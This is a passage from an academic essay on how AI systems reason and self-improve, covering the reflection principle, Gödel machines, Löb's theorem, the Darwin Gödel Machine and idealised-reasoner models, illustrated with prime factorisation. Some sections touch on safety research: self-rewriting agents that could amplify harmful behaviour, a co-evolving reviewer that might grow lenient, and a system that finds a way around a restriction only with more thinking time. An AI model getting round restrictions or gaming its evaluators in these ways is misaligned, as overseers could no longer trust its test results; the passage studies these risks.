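- **Starting credences.** Ask for credences on new questions before the system does any work on them. Training has improved them if they are closer to the truth, for example by the Brier score.

AlphaZero passes all three in some form. In the chess example, the network came to favour the h-pawn move without searching, which is as close to a belief about that position as such a program gets. Rephrasing hardly matters here, because the program receives every position in the same format. Its victories over Stockfish show skill, since most of the positions would have been new to it. The network's move probabilities and values serve as starting estimates for each search, and the search procedure stayed the same throughout training, so the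 program's gain in skill came from better starting estimates.

Self-training can also supply the starting credences that conditionalization does not specify. AlphaZero, for example, gets good starting credences for a new position by compressing the results of millions of earlier searches into its network.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME questions tripled after majority-vote training, but the model reasoned before each answer, so the higher score doesn't show that its immediate answers changed. Forced answering, as in the experiments on DeepSeek-R1, could test whether they did. There is better evidence that the model's skill changed, because Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others.

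Training may have made the model's starting credences better or worse. It rewarded agreement whether or not the majority was right, so it probably made the model more confident on new questions of the same kind. Some extra confidence was justified where the model had been underconfident, as on AIME. But the reward gives no signal for when to stop training, so a model could become overconfident even while it solves more problems.

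## How a system can trust a rewritten version of itself

Self-training changes a system's weights gradually, but a system that rewrites its own program can change its whole way of reasoning in one step. For example, the system that divided 8,051 by one prime after another could instead search for two squares whose difference is the number it wants to factor. That search finds 83 × 97 on its first attempt. But the next odd number, 8,053, is prime. Trial division shows this in 24 divisions, while a simple version of the new search tries 3,938 squares, ending with 4,027² − 4,026², which gives only 1 × 8,053.

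The system has to judge the new program by its general properties, because if it could work out all the program's answers in advance, it wouldn't need the program. Similarly, a chess player can be sure of losing to AlphaZero without being able to predict its moves. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) asks how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author can't predict exactly what a character smarter than the author would do.

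### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for trusting one's own later credences. If an agent supposes that it will later have a credence of r in H, then its credence in H on that supposition should already be r:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r

Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale property, but the reflection principle is stronger. Suppose the system's credence that 8,051 is prime is 0.11, and a proposed rewrite would use a random number generator to become certain of "prime" with probability 0.11 and of "composite" with probability 0.89. The expected later credence is 0.11, so a system that checked only the average would accept the rewrite. But the rewrite violates the reflection principle, which requires the system's credence to be 1 on the supposition that the generator will pick "prime". Its credence should stay at 0.11,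 because the generator's pick is not evidence about whether 8,051 is prime.

Christensen's counterexample to the principle is a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it expects to be confident tomorrow, but that is no reason to be confident today. William Talbott's counterexample relies on ordinary forgetting. A person who has just eaten spaghetti is sure of it, and expects to have forgotten the meal in a year. Their credence that they ate it will then depend only on how often they eat spaghetti, but they shouldn't lower it now.

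The principle does hold for an agent that is certain it will reach its later credence by conditionalizing on something true, without forgetting anything. A self-modification resembles learning when it brings the system closer to this condition. The table shows how this applies to the credence that 8,051 is prime, after division by every prime up to 79 has left a remainder and the rule of thumb puts that credence at 0.89.

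| Modification | Effect on the credence | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| More time for divisions | Falls to 0 when the system finds the factor 83 | Learning |
| A faster method that provably gives the same answers | The same, but sooner | Learning |
| Deleting the record of past divisions | Returns to 0.11 | Forgetting |
| Setting the credence to 1 to save computing time | Rises to 1, and would do so for any number | The drug |

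Over many numbers, a change that resembles learning moves the system's credences towards 1 mainly for primes and towards 0 mainly for composites, while a change that resembles the drug moves them regardless of whether the number is prime. The system should make this comparison before the change, since a successor with a corrupted method may also judge itself reliable. Logical inductors satisfy an approximate form of the reflection principle in the long run, but a system that is about to replace its own program has to decide before then.

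### The Gödel machine

A cautious system could refuse any rewrite until it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that follows this rule. Its initial software consists of a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that takes account of rewards and computing time. It generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof of a target theorem about one of them:

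utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of continuing with the present program

Once it has this proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that switching to it is better than waiting for an alternative. Continuing with the present program means continuing to search, so the utility of continuing already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof that switching is better than continuing therefore takes later alternatives into account. The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find such a rewrite. The machine can make only those improvements whose benefit it can prove with its axioms, time and memory.

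The difference-of-squares method shows how proving a method correct differs from proving it beneficial. If a and b are odd, then

ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)²

so every odd composite number is a difference of two squares that reveals its factors. This proves that the search always finds a factorisation if there is one. To prove that the rewrite is worthwhile, the machine would also need axioms about which numbers it is likely to meet. For AI systems based on language models, such proofs seem out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that even a new testing tool may help or confuse a coding program, depending on how developers trained the underlying model and on the task.

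The Gödel machine can deduce theorems from its initial axioms, but it also has an instruction that lets it read part of its own memory and add the contents to its proof as a theorem. This theorem is new evidence if the memory holds a sensor reading, but it comes from improved inference if the memory holds the output of a program the machine has just run. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find its output.

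### Löb's theorem

A successor that chooses its own actions by searching for proofs is harder to approve. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building agents much like themselves, and found a problem they call the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain it with an agent that departs from its default action only if it has a proof, in a formal theory T, that the alternative is at least as good.

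The agent now wants to build a successor that works the same way and uses the same theory. Let S(a) mean "action a is at least as good as the successor's default", and let □S(a) mean "T proves S(a)". The agent reasons as follows:

1. It reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action a only if a is the default or □S(a) holds.
2. To conclude that the successor's action will be good enough, it needs to prove □S(a) → S(a), which means that if T proves the action good enough, then it is.
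3. It can't predict which action the successor will find a proof for, so it needs this for every action, including a terrible one such as wiping the successor's memory.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.
5. If T proved everything the agent needs, it would therefore also prove S(a) for every action. The successor could then find a proof that wiping its memory is at least as good as the default.

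If T proves only truths, it can't prove the false claim about wiping the memory. By Löb's theorem, it also can't prove □S(a) → S(a) for that action, so the agent can't approve the successor by this argument. Yet the designers approved the original agent because they believed that whatever T proves is true.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and suppose we add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to it can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

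*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions the pessimistic assumption that the successor might act on any statement. The agent may be able to rule out many actions, but because of Löb's theorem, it must still prove directly in T that each remaining action is good enough. It would have to evaluate all these actions itself, which is the work it wanted the successor to do. It could instead recheck each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts, but then it could never hand over control.

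Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, because it can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is reliable. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing without it, because it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the machine could prove anything, so it might prove and adopt an excellent plan without the rewrite.

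Some rewrites avoid this problem. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial software begins with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. The machine can prove that switching to a simple lever-pressing program is better, because no later plan could recover the reward lost by waiting. It doesn't have to trust the new program's reasoning, because it can predict exactly what that program will do.

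### Partial solutions and their costs

A consistent theory can't include an axiom saying that whatever it proves is true, because Löb's theorem implies that the theory would then prove everything. Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent that relied on such an axiom could go wrong, in what they call the procrastination paradox. The agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Without the axiom, the agent can't complete this argument and presses the button at once, so the obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites also prevents this mistake.

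One solution gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

Another solution uses an infinite sequence of true theories in which each trusts the next, so the theories never run out. But each theory trusts the next only about claims that a finite calculation could refute if they were false, such as "at no time does the system destroy the world". The claim that someone will eventually press the button doesn't qualify, because no finite wait could refute it. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can express its comparison of two actions in the required form if it discounts future rewards and can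 calculate them.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that Paul Christiano's probabilistic approach, presented in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define trust by choices: one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance.

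Demski and colleagues show that an agent that maximises expected utility by choosing its whole plan in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. This kind of trust is unrealistic because the later agent does no reasoning of its own. An agent that makes its decisions separately may want to modify itself. Suppose it must choose red or green on two occasions, and it receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If its credence that it will choose red on the other occasion is 0.8, the expected payoff is $4 for red and $2 for green, so it chooses red. If it could rewrite its other choice to green, it would prefer to do that, choose green now and collect $10. To prove that the agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that such coordination problems don't arise. They call this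 assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and then look for weaker ones.

Other approaches still require proofs, but of weaker claims. In Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), a language model can propose a change to a running program along with a proof, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the change. In one example, the program is an interpreter, which runs code written in a programming language. The checker accepts a change that makes the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) multiply the three numbers, because everything that already worked still gives the same result. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The system can also change the rules for accepting modifications, but a checker one level up must approve the change. These checks protect chosen properties through many rewrites, but they don't show that any rewrite makes the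 system more useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues test each rewrite instead of requiring a proof. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to solve programming tasks. At first the agent can only run commands and view or edit whole files. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The selected agent examines records of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

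The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which has tasks from existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model's weights stayed fixed while the agents improved the code around it, for example by adding more precise editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. The table compares the original agent with the best ones found, including tests with models and benchmarks not used in the search.

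| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

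When the original agent made all the changes instead of letting improved agents modify themselves, the gains soon tapered off. This suggests the improved agents had become better at improving agents as well as at solving the test problems.

A test result is new evidence about the successor, so this method doesn't change the system by reasoning alone. People wrote the tasks and the tests, and the language models ran on their developers' computers. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) likewise counts model calls and test feedback among the resources such a system uses. Even a test run entirely on the system's own hardware would count as evidence under the omniscience test, like the earlier self-test on practice problems.

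Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it can overstate an improvement. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both, so the smaller set doesn't seem to have been easier. One would expect a gap like this from picking the highest of many noisy scores. An agent that solves 30.7% of tasks on average typically scores 6 or 7 points above or below that on a random set of 50. Coding benchmarks also don't measure everything that matters. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewrites chosen only for their scores could introduce vulnerabilities or harmful behaviour and amplify them over generations, though they found no sign of this in their experiments.

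The test also measures how well an agent codes now, but the system has to choose the agent that will lead to the best later versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), therefore scores an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Its designers prove that, under certain assumptions, access to the true score would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the score from the descendants tested so far.

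The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed procedures for selecting agents, maintaining the archive, and turning test records into proposals. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure they use to propose improvements. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine develops a reviewer alongside the coding agent and uses the reviewer's judgements before running the full benchmark. The benchmark is still needed because the reviewer also changes, so higher marks could reflect either better coding or a more lenient reviewer.

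### Changing a prior or a rule of inference

A system could also rewrite its prior, the credences it starts with. Conditionalization can't describe this, because it never changes the ratio between the credences of two worlds that both remain open. Suppose the system has a credence of 1/83 that 83 will divide the number it is testing. It then counts similar numbers, finds that 83 divides 1 in 45 of them, and changes its credence to 1/45. The odds against 83 being a factor change from 82:1 to 44:1, although the system has ruled out neither result.

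If the system already had credences about what the count would show, and about how the count bears on 8,051, it could reach the new figure by conditionalizing on the count. The change would then be ordinary logical learning. A rewrite that simply installs the new figure needs another justification, and the old prior can't supply one on grounds of accuracy. If a system has a credence of p and considers replacing it with q, the squared error it expects is

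p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is smallest when q = p. A system with a credence of 0.3 expects an error of 0.21 if it keeps that credence and 0.25 if it changes it to 0.5. A system with a groundless credence of 0.999 also expects any change to increase its error, so a coherent system will regard its own prior as the most accurate one available. By a similar calculation, it will expect conditionalization to give more accurate credences than any other way of responding to evidence, if it ignores the computation required. A system that prefers to keep its prior may therefore still have a bad one. The first theorem of Demski and colleagues, for example, does not require the agent's prior to be accurate.

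A system with incoherent credences has better grounds for changing them. Just before the system divides 8,053 by 89, the rule of thumb gives a credence of 0.904 that 8,053 is prime, but the system's other credences imply 0.989. The accuracy argument that Hofweber and colleagues use for language models shows that some coherent set of credences would have a smaller error in every possible world. The system can therefore have a reason to revise its credences without observing anything, although the argument doesn't determine which coherent set to adopt.

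A track record can also justify a new prior. The system could compare two priors on numbers it has already factorised and adopt the one with the smaller error. Like a benchmark score, the comparison is useful only if future questions resemble past ones. A system might even adopt a prior it expects to be less accurate if doing so saves enough computing time.

If a new rule of inference is only a shortcut to conclusions the old rules could already reach, like the difference-of-squares method, the system can prove with its old rules that the shortcut is safe. But it can't use a consistent theory T to justify a rule that lets it accept whatever T proves, because T would then have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. The program *climber* lets a system add stronger axioms only if each comes with a certificate of soundness that a checker can verify in a separate formal language, so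 someone has to trust that language first.

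## When an idealised reasoner is a good model of an AI system

People often predict what a far more capable AI system would do by asking what a perfect reasoner would do in its place, because they can't test a system that doesn't exist yet. How good the prediction is depends on whether the real system's limits matter to the question.

### Three idealised agents

The simplest model is the expected-utility maximiser. Its credences obey the laws of probability and change by conditionalization, and it gives each possible outcome o a number U(o), its utility. For each action a, it calculates

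EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

and takes the action with the highest total. The model assumes that these calculations take no time. Theorists use it to predict the general character of advanced AI rather than particular actions. As Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* notes, writers who expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility typically go on to suggest that it will behave in potentially dangerous ways.

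A maximiser needs starting credences. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, supplies them for predicting a sequence of symbols. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could have produced the sequence so far. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight.

Suppose the nth digit of a string is 1 if n is prime and 0 otherwise, and the predictor has seen the first 8,050 digits. One short program tests each number and prints the result. Another does the same, except that it prints a 1 in place 8,051. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write, this program has about a millionth of the weight of the other. With only these two hypotheses, the credence that the next digit is 1 would be about one in a million. The predictor reaches this credence without doing any division, because the theory assumes that every program's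 output is available, however long the program needs to run.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions and rewards. At each step it acts, then receives an observation o and a reward r, such as +1 for winning a game. Its action at step k is

a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ over o_k, r_k … max over a_m of Σ over o_m, r_m of (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that would return exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The rest of the formula covers the future steps up to m, alternating between AIXI's best choice and an average over what the environment might do next.

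Theorists use Solomonoff induction to describe the best possible prediction from data, and AIXI to describe the best possible behaviour in an unknown environment. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) calls AIXI optimal, meaning that no other agent does better in every environment. This claim is modest because another agent could still do better in most environments. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) makes the stronger claim that AIXI is the most intelligent general-purpose agent, but cites only partial proofs.

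No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI, because no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's credences by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimates approach the right value, though nobody can tell how close they are. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI can't be approximated even in this way. AIXI has to pick the better of two actions however small the difference between them, and their estimated values could keep switching order forever. An agent that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best avoids the problem. Programmers can also limit the length and running time of the programs the agent considers, but this produces a bounded agent.

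AIXI also has no accurate hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI agent, because its hypotheses cover only environments that a program can at least approximate, and AIXI is not one of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hutter's framework to define an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

### Reasons for idealising

Stalnaker distinguishes four reasons why someone might model a real agent as logically omniscient:

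- **Underlying mechanism.** The model describes the basic process, which other forces then disturb.
- **Simplification.** The agent's limits make too little difference to be worth including.
- **Norm.** The model describes how the agent ought to reason.
- **Lack of a better theory.** Nobody knows how to describe a less perfect agent.

In *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, Yap (2014) defends logically omniscient agents as descriptive models like those physicists use. A frictionless plane is unrealistic, but it is a good model for some questions and a bad one for others. Scientists use some idealisations to make calculations manageable, and drop them when computers improve. Other idealisations leave out whatever makes no difference to the phenomenon being studied.

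A frictionless plane is a poor model for studying brakes, because brakes work by friction. Stalnaker's objection to modelling computation with an omniscient agent is roughly the same: the agent has nothing left to compute. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson adds that if people were omniscient, nobody could explain why they think about facts they already know, which is most of what philosophers do. The appeal to an underlying mechanism fails for the same reason. A block slides with or without friction, so a physicist can start with the frictionless case and add friction later. But the system finds out that 8,051 is composite by dividing, so a model that leaves out division has no process to add corrections to.

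Simplification is a better reason to use an idealised reasoner as a model, provided the inferences that matter are easy for the system. Suppose two computers exchange messages over an unreliable line, and an engineer wants to know whether each can tell that the other has received the last one. The inferences are short, so treating the computers as logically omniscient does no harm. Now suppose they encrypt their messages with a public key, and the engineer wants to know what an eavesdropper can learn. The key and the encrypted text together determine the message, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper could read everything, and the model would wrongly imply that the encryption is useless.

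Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, likewise say that omniscience is a problem in many applications but not all. Researchers don't always say which kind of application they have in mind. Kasbergen (2017), in *Abstractions and Idealisations in Epistemic Logic*, found so little discussion of aims in the literature that she interviewed ten logicians. Their views on the purpose of their models differed greatly.

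The lack of a better theory is now a weaker excuse for modelling an AI system as an idealised reasoner, because logical inductors offer a less idealised standard, though not yet a practical one.

### Whether rationality requires omniscience

Hacking, Christopher Cherniak, Alvin Goldman, Philip Kitcher, Richard Foley and others object to treating logical omniscience as a norm. They argue that a theory of rationality for humans has to take account of what humans can do. Foley adds that if knowing all of logic is ideal, knowing every fact about the world should be just as ideal, yet nobody calls people irrational for not knowing how many stars there are.

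Christensen answers Foley with an example about two people. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near one is in danger, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that anyone near a cub is in danger, but not that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. An agent that eliminated every mistake like Kelly's would be logically omniscient, but Cherry could not work out where Kelly is, however well she reasoned.

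Smithies says in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* that a demon who deceived someone's senses would leave them rational but mistaken. If the demon made contradictions seem true to them, they would no longer be rational.

The critics can accept that Kelly made a mistake and still deny that anyone ought to do what is impossible. Christensen replies that we call a person with paranoid delusions irrational without implying that they could do better. He compares rationality to a car's efficiency, which engineers can improve even though no car will ever be perfectly efficient. Smithies distinguishes two senses of "ought". People ought to be omniscient in the sense that an ideal requires it, but nobody should blame them for falling short.

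In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr argues that the two sides rank beliefs as better or worse in the same way, and disagree only about which limits to hold fixed. Suppose a library book is due at six o'clock, and at twenty to six the borrower is an hour away. It is true that she ought to return the book by six. It is also true that she ought to return it tomorrow and pay the fine, because this second statement takes as given that she can't arrive in time.

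Carr thinks the ideal standard is still more fundamental, because any other standard depends on convention and on an arbitrary choice of limits. In one of her examples, a fictional mathematician leaps directly from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so an ideal standard allows it, but most people would call it a lucky guess. For an AI system, engineers can state the limits exactly, for example as a number of seconds on a particular computer, but they still have to choose the number.

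Christensen later came to doubt that an ideal agent would be certain of every logical truth, for much the same reason that Skipper gives in the case of the infallible Dr. Smart. An agent with only moderate evidence of its own reliability apparently cannot both respect logic perfectly and let its confidence reflect that evidence.

Even so, an idealised reasoner can be a poor predictor of a real reasoner's credences. Smithies describes a list of 50 theorems and 50 false statements, all so complicated that he could only guess which were which. He thinks it reasonable to have a credence of 0.5 in each, while an omniscient agent would have a credence of 1 in the theorems and 0 in the rest. Anyone who used the omniscient agent to predict his credences would be wrong about all 100, even though Smithies had reasoned well.

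### The argument from exploitation

There is also an argument that sufficiently capable systems will in fact come close to the ideal. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, traces it to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Capable systems avoid errors that others could exploit.
2. Only coherent agents, which act as if they maximise expected utility, avoid such errors.
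3. So we can model capable systems as ideal agents.

The standard illustration is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for each swap to an option it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It now has A again and is £3 poorer.

Circular preferences are clearly a mistake, but an agent can avoid the losing trades they allow without maximising expected utility. Suppose a system that buys computers can't rank a fast machine against a reliable one, even with £10 off the fast one. It might give up the discounted fast machine for the reliable one, then swap that for the fast machine at full price, losing £10. It can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Its preferences are still incomplete, so it doesn't maximise expected utility in the usual sense. The argument relies on the claim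 that every agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a strategy worse than another one available to it. Thornley denies that any theorem proves this.

The argument also depends on who might exploit the system. Only someone who knows that 8,051 is composite can be sure of profiting by selling the system a ticket that pays out if the number is prime. If "exploitable" includes errors that only a bettor with perfect mathematical knowledge could exploit, avoiding them all takes logical omniscience, which no real system will achieve. If it includes only errors that some real opponent could exploit, a capable system may well avoid most of them, but it doesn't need coherent credences to do so. Even a logical inductor, which no efficient trader can exploit, may have incoherent credences on any given day. The argument works only if "exploitable" has the narrower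 sense in the premise about capable systems and the broader sense in the premise about coherent agents.

Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion may be empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* explains. For example, a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So to predict anything, we also need to know something about what the system values.

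AI Impacts defends a weaker conclusion, that advanced systems face some pressure to become more coherent. A system may have reason to fix preferences that cost it money, its developers may fix them, or more coherent systems may outcompete it. This seems right, but the pressure should be strongest for errors that are frequent, serious and easy to correct. A program that trades thousands of times a day will probably lose any circular preferences. It may never correct its credence about the factors of a 600-digit number, because finding them would take more computation than the correction is worth.

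### Why more computing power is not enough

More computing power would not make a system logically omniscient. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. A program can list the logical truths, so it will eventually confirm any particular one. But if a sentence isn't a logical truth, the program may search forever. A faster computer goes through the list faster, but at any point there are still infinitely many truths it hasn't reached.

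Even where a program can settle every question, it may take too long on large ones to be practical. Any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" has a finite truth table, but each extra letter doubles the number of rows. A formula with 100 letters has about 10^30 rows, and a computer that checks a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more letters in the same time. Some methods solve many large formulas quickly, but no known method is fast in every case.

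Aaronson regards such differences in difficulty as central to what we mean by knowledge. He points out that a person may know a fact when asked one way but not another, and that no sharp boundary separates what people already know from what they know only once asked. He concludes that knowing whether individual propositions are true is only a small part of knowledge. A more powerful computer therefore extends what a system can work out, but much further for some kinds of question than for others.

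Defenders of the argument from exploitation can reply that a system can look ideal to people without being ideal. If people could spot an error in a much more capable system, the system could spot it too and would correct it, so people should expect the system to appear coherent to them. This is good advice for an amateur playing chess against AlphaZero, who does best to assume that it will find the strongest move.

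A weak observer can sometimes tell that a much stronger system is not an ideal reasoner. Anyone with a laptop can quickly find two 300-digit primes and multiply them, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product within a lifetime. Suppose someone gives a capable system the product and asks for the last digit of the smaller prime. The digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the system should have a credence of about a quarter in each. A logically omniscient agent would be certain of the correct digit. The person who chose the primes also knows it, so they can recognise the system's uncertainty as a departure from the ideal.

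### When the answer depends on thinking time

An ideal agent's answer depends only on its information, while a real system's answer also depends on how long it thinks. Suppose engineers use the system that divides by one prime after another to approve numbers for encryption keys, which must be prime. (Real keys need far larger numbers.) They test it on the 225 numbers between 7,000 and 9,000 with no prime factor up to 79. To save time, they allow twenty-two divisions per number and tell it to approve any number that seems more likely than not to be prime, and it approves all 225.

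If the system were ideal, extra time could not change its decisions, and the engineers could rely on the test. But with two more divisions per number, the same system rejects eight of them, including 8,051. Extra effort improves its decisions here, but it can also create new risks, because a system that finds no way around a restriction in a short test might find one with more time.

Experiments by Boppana and colleagues (2026) suggest when this matters for language models. A quick test would have predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers well on MMLU, but much less well on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, where its answers improved as it reasoned. The experiments interrupted a model that was reasoning at length, and a model set to low effort from the start may reason differently, so the results are only indirect evidence about effort settings.

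OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts are a more extreme case. The average result took so much computing that a test allowing one minute per problem would probably have missed most of the results. But more thinking doesn't always change a model's conclusions, as Slocum and colleagues (2025) found with the false beliefs they implanted.

Engineers can therefore run the same test at several levels of effort and check whether the answers change. If they don't, ignoring thinking time becomes more reasonable for questions of that kind, though the answers could still change with more effort. By the rule of thumb, the system's credence that 8,051 is prime passes one half at the fifth division. The system would therefore wrongly call 8,051 prime at every limit from five to twenty-two divisions, and would answer correctly only at twenty-three.
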